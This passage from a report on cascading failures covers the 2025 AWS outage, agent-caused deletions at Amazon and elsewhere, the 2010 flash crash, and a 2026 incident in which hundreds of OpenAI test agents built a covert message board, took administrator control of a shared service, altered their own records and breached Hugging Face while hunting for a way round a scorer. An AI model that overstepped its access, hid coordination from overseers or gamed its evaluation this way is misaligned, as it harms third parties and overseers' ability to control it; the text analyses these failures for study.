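The automation could not recover from these states on its own. None of the Enactors could repair the address record, and the server manager kept retrying when it needed less work. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, so the engineers had to work one out while taking care not to cause further damage. At 9:36 AM, they turned off a safeguard that they had concluded was doing harm. The automation could not have corrected this fault itself, because a program that relies on health checks to decide which machines work can't use those checks to detect that they are wrong.

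The engineers were also slower than the automation. They took 50 minutes to find the source of the first failure, and they decided to switch off failover two hours and 44 minutes after the first alert about health checks. Some of their own tools had failed along with DynamoDB, which delayed the repair. People shortened the outage but didn't prevent it. Asking them to approve every change of address would have been impractical, and A's update and B's clean-up would each have looked routine to them anyway.

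Afterwards, Amazon disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also said it would limit incoming work in its network-update systems according to the length of the queue, and build new tests of the server manager's recovery. By Bronson and colleagues' reasoning, the queue limit may be more valuable than the fix to the Enactors, because it can interrupt an overload whatever its cause. Five months before the outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) had shown how engineers could use models and simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable.

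Amazon also planned a "velocity control", which limits how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. Suppose a faulty check marks 100 working machines as dead. If the system may remove only five per minute, engineers have 20 minutes to notice before all the machines are removed. But when the machines really are dead, some traffic will keep going to them for up to 20 minutes. Stock exchanges accept a similar drawback when they pause trading. For agents, the equivalent might be an hourly cap on how many files each one can delete or how many servers it can shut down.

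### Outages that involved AI agents

In mid-December 2025, two months after the Virginia outage, AWS had a smaller one that did involve an AI agent. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* recounts the newspaper's story, which relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to that story, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

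Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* also quotes Amazon as calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and saying it had seen no evidence that they made mistakes more common.

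These accounts disagree more about blame than about what happened. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (Hart, 2026) reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but that it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended. Those permissions let Kiro delete a live system to make an ordinary change, and it chose to do so. An engineer with the same access could have done the same, but would probably have hesitated. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so a second person is involved whether a human or an agent proposes the change.

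A dispute over AI's role in failures at Amazon's shopping site followed in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. A briefing note for a meeting, quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a run of incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected a lot at once. Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that AI-written code caused none of them, and that it had not introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

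Even in Amazon's account, one incident closely resembles the planted-error experiments. An AI tool took inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, an engineer followed the advice, and the company's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Xie and colleagues' agents passed on an outdated notice in much the same way, but at Amazon the error also passed through a person, who didn't stop it.

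Agents have also caused damage outside Amazon. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated the live system as duplicates that were safe to delete and erased years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and blamed himself for letting the agent carry out the changes from start to finish without the usual checks.

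These cases give only weak support to the claim that AI agents will make outages like October's more common. In the Kiro and Grigorev cases, an agent did serious damage in one place, but the failure didn't spread to other systems. The reports also don't include how many changes agents made without trouble, so we can't use them to judge whether agents make more mistakes per change than people do. Nolan cites a CodeRabbit analysis of 470 proposed code changes that found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human code. But CodeRabbit sells code reviews, and most such issues would never cause an outage.

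The number of changes may matter more than the quality of each one. In Huang and colleagues' study, about 45 per cent of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty update, or bugs that had gone unnoticed. If agents let a company make twice as many changes, each as safe as before, it should expect about twice as many triggers of this kind. Agents might also shorten outages by finding the cause sooner. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that diagnosed a fault in under 14 minutes and left the decision to an engineer. But a quick diagnosis would have saved at most 50 minutes of the first failure in October, and the server manager would still have had to deal with expired leases across the region.

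## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain either move. The programs behind this "flash crash" belonged to many competing firms, and no firm could inspect or stop another's, whereas Amazon owned all the programs at fault in its outage and could switch them off.

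The programs followed fixed rules and used no language model. Like the two booksellers' programs, they never exchanged messages, but each reacted to prices and trading volumes that the others had helped to create.

### A seller that followed volume and ignored price

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the main account of the crash that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary.

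Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 PM New York time, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect its existing investments against a fall in share prices.

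Each minute, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The rule has some logic because a busy market can usually absorb more sales. The whole sale took about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, when the same company entered some orders by hand and used programs that also considered price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

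Volume is a poor guide to demand because it counts every trade, including those between traders who plan to sell again immediately. Many of the fund's first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little. They built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. The extra trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

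To see how strong this loop could become, suppose other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the fund sells changes hands k times in the next minute, counting the fund's own sale. If the volume in one minute is V, the volume in the next is 10,000 + 0.09kV, so the loop gain is 0.09k.

| Times each contract changes hands (k) | Loop gain | Market volume per minute | Fund's sales per minute |
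|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | settles near 11,000 | about 990 |
| 5 | 0.45 | settles near 18,200 | about 1,640 |
| 10 | 0.90 | settles at 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | 1.08 | keeps growing | keep growing |

The 10,000 is invented, but the threshold for runaway selling depends only on the 9 per cent target. If k, the number of times each contract changes hands, is more than about 11, the selling accelerates until the whole order is sold. The fund chose the 9 per cent, but k depended on traders it knew nothing about, just as each bookseller knew only one of the two multipliers.

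### The last fifteen seconds

The E-mini fell by about 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. In those 15 seconds the price fell by another 1.7 per cent, and the standing offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

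Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the E-mini trades of more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May 2010 and the three days before. They classified 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders. As a group, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers, who also make money by buying and reselling, never held more than 1,500. Some long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than others wanted to buy. The high-frequency traders and market makers could pass these contracts among themselves but had never been willing to hold so many.

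The high-frequency traders kept to their usual strategy during the crash. As prices fell, the relationship between price changes and their holdings stayed much as it had been on the previous three days, whereas the market makers' changed. On those ordinary days, the high-frequency traders made 34 per cent of the purchases in which a buyer accepted the best price on offer, but 58 per cent of the last such purchases before the price rose. They quickly bought whatever remained at the old price, and when prices were falling they quickly sold to the remaining buyers at the old price. This had done no obvious damage earlier that week, but they continued to do it on 6 May, when there were far fewer buyers.

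The fall spread from futures in Chicago to shares in New York through arbitrage, the practice of profiting from price gaps between nearly identical assets. Some firms bought the cheap E-minis and sold either the shares themselves or SPY, a fund that holds shares in the same 500 companies. Such trades usually keep prices in the two markets in line, and on 6 May they pulled share prices down with the futures.

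At 2:45:28, a circuit breaker at the Chicago exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but no trades took place. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, the market reopened slightly higher and then gained more than 40 points, nearly 4 per cent of its lowest level, in three minutes. By 3:08, the E-mini was almost back to where it had been before the drop.

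### Safety pauses that removed the buyers

The worst prices for individual shares came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop trading when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges might later cancel some trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could follow only some of their usual shares.

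Each pause made sense for the firm that made it, but so many firms paused at once that some shares had no real buyers. Market makers had to quote prices at all times, so those who had withdrawn posted "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as one cent or as high as $100,000. Orders to sell at any available price then traded against these quotes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50.

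Most prices were normal again by about 3:00, once people had checked their systems and returned to the market. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

People restored the market, but nobody was buying while they decided what to do. A company could face the same problem if other systems depend on its agents and those agents all stop and wait for approval when something looks odd.

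### The dispute over the cause

The regulators treated the fund's program as the trigger, although they never claimed it was the only cause. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". He later told the trade magazine ai-CIO that the sale was the first domino to fall but fell no harder than the others.

CME Group (2010), which had an interest in showing that its market worked, objected that the fund made less than 5 per cent of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It also pointed out that the fund did more than half its selling while prices were rising.

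The second point is consistent with the regulators' own figures. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or about 2,700 a minute, while prices fell. It sold the other 40,000 or so in the six minutes after the pause, or nearly 7,000 a minute, while prices recovered. Prices rose despite the faster selling because buyers had returned, so the program's sales can't explain the fall by themselves.

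The 5 per cent figure is harder to reconcile with the regulators' account, in which the seller kept speeding up. If volume is rising, a program that sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume will make up less than 9 per cent of the current minute's volume. But its share would fall to 5 per cent only if volume grew by 80 per cent every minute.

ai-CIO reported a different explanation from Nanex, a market data firm that obtained the fund's own trading records. Nanex found that the program stopped completely when prices fell sharply, and it blamed the firms that had bought the contracts and then resold 2,000 or more at a time as fast as they could. The regulators had also described this reselling, so much of the disagreement was about which step to call the cause.

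In April 2015, the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel (CFTC, 2015). Sarao's program displayed four to six very large sell orders at once. It kept moving them to stay at least three or four price steps from the best offer, where others could see them but were unlikely to accept them. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May the program ran for over two hours before the drop and put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the market. The orders resembled planted false statements, because other programs used the list of waiting orders as information about supply.

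Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a proposed settlement announced by CFTC (2016), Sarao also admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May. These admissions did not establish how much Sarao's trading had contributed to the crash.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, used data from 34 trading days to estimate that contribution. They measured how the E-mini's price changed in the five seconds after sell orders built up at the distances Sarao favoured. A typical set of Sarao's orders, 2,400 contracts, was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent). The E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash.

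Even this tiny effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded 6 May, as one would expect if Sarao's program happened to be running while prices fell for other reasons. Similar build-ups of sell orders had occurred on several days in late April and early May without a crash. Aldrich and colleagues concluded that the fund's sale, in an already unsettled market, was enough to explain the crash.

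Their estimate makes it unlikely that Sarao's orders pushed prices down directly. But it is an average over mostly calm days, so it may not apply to a market close to collapse. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can now rule out that some programs were watching distant orders for signs of trouble and stopped buying because of them.

### Why better records did not settle it

The data that Kirilenko and colleagues used included the time of each trade to the nearest second and the order of trades within that second, but not orders that were never carried out. Sarao cancelled the vast majority of the spoof orders, so almost none of them appear in the data. Prices and traders' holdings affect each other within the same second, so Kirilenko and colleagues made no claim about which caused which.

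Aldrich and colleagues found that orders for SPY in New Jersey typically responded to E-mini trades in Chicago within 7 or 8 milliseconds, fast enough for more than a hundred successive reactions in one second. They therefore used records that were accurate to the millisecond and also showed orders waiting to be filled. These records allowed them to test the case against Sarao and can show the order of events. They can't show what would have happened without the fund or without Sarao, because the researchers lacked the programs' code and could not rerun the afternoon.

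Simulations are less realistic than studies of actual trading, but they let researchers remove one group of traders and observe the effect. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) simulated a market with and without high-frequency traders. Crashes of at least 5 per cent followed by a recovery within 30 minutes occurred only when high-frequency traders were present. This shows that fast trading can produce such crashes under the model's assumptions, but it doesn't identify the cause of the 2010 crash.

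The effect of the five-second pause is similarly uncertain. The regulators and CME Group credited it with stopping the fall, and the timing supports them. But Aldrich and colleagues found that SPY orders stopped responding to E-mini prices for about eight minutes after the pause, and that the largest price gaps between the two came during the recovery. They also found that public reports of some SPY trades had been arriving later and later since the crash began. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to carry a "delayed" label, so traders could tell that these prices were out of date. Either the pause or the label might have brought buyers back, or the pause might have made the label possible.

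### Trading limits since 2010

The crash exposed a gap in the existing circuit breakers. The market-wide rules, adopted after the 1987 crash, applied only to falls of at least 10 per cent and did not take effect on 6 May. The Chicago pause covered futures but not shares. From June 2010, the SEC tested a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares on every US exchange for five minutes if the price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five minutes. It also banned stub quotes later that year.

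This kind of pause begins only after a bad trade. In 2013, the exchanges started to replace it with "limit up–limit down", which blocks trades outside a band around the average price of the last five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5 per cent either way during the main part of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The market-wide limits also became tighter. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 now normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends the day's trading.

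The new bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy sent prices down sharply at the opening. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares). The rules prevented trades at prices like one cent for Accenture, but the pauses made funds hard to price. Traders need to know the value of the shares a fund holds, and many of those shares had not opened or had stopped trading. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. One that tracked the S&P 500 briefly dropped by about a quarter while the index was down about 5 per cent. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

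Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, had already raised a more basic objection: the price limit that triggers a trading halt can draw prices towards it. Suppose an investor plans to sell tomorrow, and the market is one percentage point away from a halt. The investor sells today to avoid the risk of being unable to sell tomorrow. If enough others do the same, their sales cause the halt they feared.

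China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example of this "magnet effect". A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index of large companies fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. On 7 January, trading resumed after the first halt and the index reached the second limit within minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that day, in its first week of use.

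The American limits did better in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days, and the market didn't go on to reach the 13 per cent limit on any of them. The wider gap between the limits may have helped, because investors had less reason to expect a second halt soon after the first. But there were only four halts, all during an emergency in which central banks were also intervening, so we can't tell how much the rule contributed. The evidence supports short pauses with well-spaced limits that apply to connected markets at the same time. It gives less support to the idea that any pause is better than none.

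Amazon's planned "velocity control" resembles a price band more than a halt, because other work continues.

### Language models as traders

In 2010, trading firms wrote or bought their own programs, so their rules differed, but many firms that use language models will rent them from the same few suppliers. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of similar models could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike in a crisis, making the crisis worse. It also said a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and take actions that make such stress more likely.

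Experiments give some reassurance about the danger of AI agents herding, or following the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, written for the US Federal Reserve, the economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models in place of people. Each participant had some private information and could also see what others had done. The models relied mainly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had. They still herded when the instructions steered them towards maximising profit and following others was the profitable choice.

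*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a trading game known for producing bubbles among human players. The models kept prices closer to the asset's true value than people did, and their strategies varied less.

That last result matters because agents can act alike without copying each other. Suppose 100 trading agents each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a false rumour for a reason to sell. If their mistakes are independent, about 10 will sell, and the chance that at least 30 will is less than one in a million. If they all run on one model and make the same mistake together, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 will sell. The average number of sellers is the same in both cases, and neither group is herding in the sense that Hansen and Lee tested. Real agents will fall between these cases, because their instructions and data differ even when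 they share a model.

Laboratory games also leave out much of what went wrong in 2010, such as the speed, the firms that stopped trading and the links between markets. To judge the risk in real markets, regulators would need to know which firms' agents depend on which models, and how much those agents may trade without approval. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked much of the data they needed.

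## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part, without being told to, in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had set each agent to work alone on a security test, but the agents found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI discovered their part in the attack only a week after it ended. Unlike the programs in the stock market crash, these agents ran on language models and wrote to each other in clipped English.

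Two accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' actions from records they studied at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The other account, OpenAI's own technical report, covered the causes of the attack and the company's response.

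### A test that some agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. In each task, the agent is given one flaw in a program and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the flaws can't be used this way, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to break into as instructed. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any model.

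From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with enough computing budget to run for days. It switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. Each agent had its own sealed environment without direct internet access, but they all fetched software from the same internal service. This created an unplanned connection between the agents, because the service didn't keep its users' activity separate and an agent could see traces of what others had requested.

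About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. Agents could stop once they solved their tasks, so those with impossible tasks kept searching and often ended up at the shared service. The 22 per cent of tasks that no model had solved made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

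### A habit that survived a clean-up

The messages had begun two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file during training left a note on the shared service asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI thinks the practice grew out of legitimate training, in which models exchange messages through an official tool. In one training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

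People at OpenAI saw parts of this at least three times. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the notes. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought down the shared service, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it had found and erased the old messages. When testing resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand that the message board existed or why it mattered.

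By the next afternoon, agents were leaving messages again on a new board. Erasing the old messages had not changed whatever the models had learned in training. Some hours later, an agent that didn't know about the new board started another, which became the main one. Two separate starts on the same day suggest that the models shared a tendency to create message boards, rather than that one agent had an unusual idea. OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

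### How the board grew

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 11 PM | An agent with an impossible task posts a request for help, which starts the main board |
| 9 July, about 2 AM | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July, about 5 AM | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 10 July, 9:41 AM | An agent posts working Hugging Face login details that it found on the internet |
| 11 July, 4:38 AM | An agent obtains private data from a Hugging Face server |
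| 11 July, about 4 PM | Agents gain control of a server; most messages now concern the attack |
| 12 July, about 1:30 AM | Many agents' runs stop at the same moment |
| 13 July, 2:14 PM | Agents take their last recorded action at Hugging Face |
| 19 July, 12:03 PM | OpenAI receives a security alert |
| 19 July, 5:37 PM | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. This growth came partly from agents attracting one another and partly from OpenAI launching more agents on 10 and 11 July, many of which also found the board.

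At first, the agents' work had little to do with Hugging Face. Within hours, they had a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks as intended. They could have submitted those answers, but they had read the paper that describes the test and concluded that a scorer would also check how they had obtained each one. Although OpenAI ran no such check, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to evade one, and that search led to the attack.

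As in Yu and colleagues' experiments, one agent's error did less harm than an error in shared material. Other agents on the board quickly refuted one agent's forecast of when their computing environments would next restart, though a later forecast of the same kind led some to rush their plans. The mistake about the scorer lasted throughout. It came from a document that any agent could read, and the agents had no easy way to test it.

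### The turn on 11 July

Some agents hoped that Hugging Face stored records from similar tests, which might show how the scoring worked. Only about a fifth of the agents on the board were involved when one obtained data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July. Another agent repeated and posted the result, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 per cent of them took part, though some only briefly. Later arrivals brought the total to about 700.

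The shared board helps explain the speed. Fully isolated agents can't meet Xie and colleagues' condition for a claim to spread, βρ(A) > δ, because their ρ(A) is 0. If 533 agents all read each other's posts, ρ(A) is 532. Even if every agent lost interest after one round (δ = 1), an idea would spread as long as more than one in 532 readers took it up. The real ρ(A) was lower because no agent could read everything. By 9 July, the list of top-level messages alone filled 14 megabytes. But an idea could still have spread with far fewer connections.

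The 90 per cent figure describes only agents that had already spent hours on an unauthorised board, mostly because their tasks were impossible. It doesn't mean that nine in ten of all the agents OpenAI launched would have joined, since the great majority never used the board.

### What the coordinators did

About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent introduced itself to the founder. It had the same task as the founder but much more computing budget left. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent began assigning work to others, who often passed parts of it on. While active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample is small, the true share could be between about a sixth and a half.

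This agent did not lead the attack. Its share of assignments fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to 5 per cent on 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. It asked some agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test, and seemed to lose interest when they found none. The agent that first gained control of a Hugging Face server became a more important coordinator and assigned other agents to separate parts of the attack.

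Most agents didn't need an order to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The coordinators therefore seem to have done more to organise the attack than to recruit agents.

### How it ended

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including all 11 that an analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended these runs, because they saw no sign that the agents expected their budgets to run out together. They don't know what it was, and OpenAI's account doesn't explain it.

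Activity then fell sharply, but we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the coordinators, because many ordinary agents disappeared at the same moment and the attack had produced little that helped with the scoring. Over the next day, the remaining agents still copied a large private dataset and four private code repositories.

Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access. Some of the agents treated this as a technical fault and waited for the service to recover. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agents took roughly 17,600 actions in four and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its system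 so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day.

When Hugging Face published this statement on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began to learn that the agents were its own on 19 July, when an alert about unusual activity on its systems led staff to the security test. They started to shut the test down about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found login details that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack, and this discovery connected the two investigations.

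Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model. They found material that earlier agents had left on the shared service and used it to regain administrator control. Ending the earlier agents' runs had not prevented this, because their discoveries were still in storage where other agents could find them.

None of the agents alerted a person. In about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But responders had already traced an alert to the message board in June, and the test continued.

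### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and their understanding changed each time. They began with records from about 80 agents and soon had records from 285, but these contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The final set, from about 1,300 agents, covered more than 90 per cent of the activity on the board. Until the third visit, they thought the main coordinator's name referred to a phase of a project. Some agents had also altered parts of their own records, which made the reconstruction harder.

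Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. These analyst agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators didn't notice the analyst agents lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

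OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, could remove any non-public information, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. They accepted computing credits but no payment. They acknowledge that they made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. They checked that their records were complete by tracing a random sample of messages back to the agents that sent them, so the counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the findings about motives.

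### Imitation or cooperation

The attack on 11 July seems to have spread partly through imitation. Agents often joined whatever others were doing without much thought about whether it would help with their own tasks, and many had only a vague hope of finding something useful at Hugging Face. They often recognised that the attack was outside the rules, but very rarely refused to take part. One agent called it malicious and stayed out. Another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

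Harmless habits also spread by copying. The first agent to create a personal mailbox on the board never received a message. Another agent had the same idea on 10 July, apparently independently, and this time other agents adopted it. One agent copied the format about seven minutes after a new mailbox appeared. The agents in the naming game settled on a letter in much the same way.

But much of the behaviour looks like deliberate cooperation. Agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, and they set up rules for pausing or vetoing an action. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. These rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, received no answer and went ahead.

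The agents also had similar aims. Of the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and only 21 in helping their peers. An AI analyst assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail.

If the labels are roughly right, they suggest a shared aim rather than simple imitation, but the agents could have shared an aim without sharing a plan. Most of them were copies of one model, stuck on the same kind of problem and mistaken about the scoring in the same way. Like the 100 imaginary traders that share a model, they might have reacted the same way to the same news, even if none of them cared what the others did.

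To help separate these explanations, researchers could tell some agents only that there was a way into Hugging Face, and tell others that hundreds of agents were already using it. If both groups joined equally often, imitation would probably explain little. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test on the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

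## Tracing a failure to an agent, a step or an organisation

People who investigate a failure need to know what happened, which step caused it, and who is responsible for it. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. After the market crash of 2010, the regulators and their critics agreed on much of what had happened but disagreed about which step caused it.

Reid and colleagues describe three ways the search for a cause can go wrong. The record may have gaps, or different agents may hold different pieces of it. The record may be complete, but nobody can tell which step mattered. Or there may be no single step that mattered, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

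To avoid gaps, they recommend logging every action, handoff and intermediate result, along with the context each agent had when it acted. Each running copy of an agent also needs its own permanent identity, because a log that names only the model can't show which of 500 copies sent a message. The log should be kept where the agents can't edit it, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack altered their own records.

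### The decisive error

Most research on automatic tracing uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Take a failed run, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the run continue from there. If it now succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error. In symbols, let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Step t is decisive if

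Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If several steps meet this condition, the researchers blame the earliest. This works well when one agent looks up the wrong exchange rate and three others use it, because correcting the rate corrects everything that follows.

The definition doesn't work when two mistakes are each enough to cause the failure. Suppose a team of agents orders chairs for a wedding on Saturday. One agent enters the address of the wrong venue, and another books delivery for Monday. Correcting only the address gets the chairs to the right venue two days late, and correcting only the date gets them to the wrong venue on time. Neither correction turns failure into success, so the run has no decisive error, even though two agents made mistakes.

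We could instead look for the smallest set of corrections that would have saved the run, which here is the address and the date together. But a log of 30 steps contains 435 pairs of steps and more than 4,000 sets of three to check. Alternatively, we could rely on Zhang and colleagues' statement that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting the address would also repair the date, so the address agent would take all the blame because it acted first. But a harmless typing error at the start of the run would then count as decisive too.

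The opposite problem arises when a failure needs two mistakes. Suppose the delivery date is right, but one agent enters the wrong address and a checking agent approves it. Correcting either step would have saved the order, but the earliest-step rule blames the agent that entered the address. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the point at which failure became inevitable. They would blame the checker, because the order was recoverable until the checker missed the error. Two investigators could therefore agree on every fact in the log and name different agents.

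A run can also fail when every step is correct. Suppose a hotel has one room left. Two booking agents check at the same moment, both see a free room, and both sell it. Each action was right given what the agent had seen, so there is no wrong action to replace. If either agent had started a few seconds later, it would have found the hotel full. A timing fault also emptied DynamoDB's address record in the Amazon outage. Zhang and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so their definition doesn't cover two simultaneous sales. The remedy is to change the design, for example by reserving the room while an agent completes the booking.

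### How often automatic tracing is right

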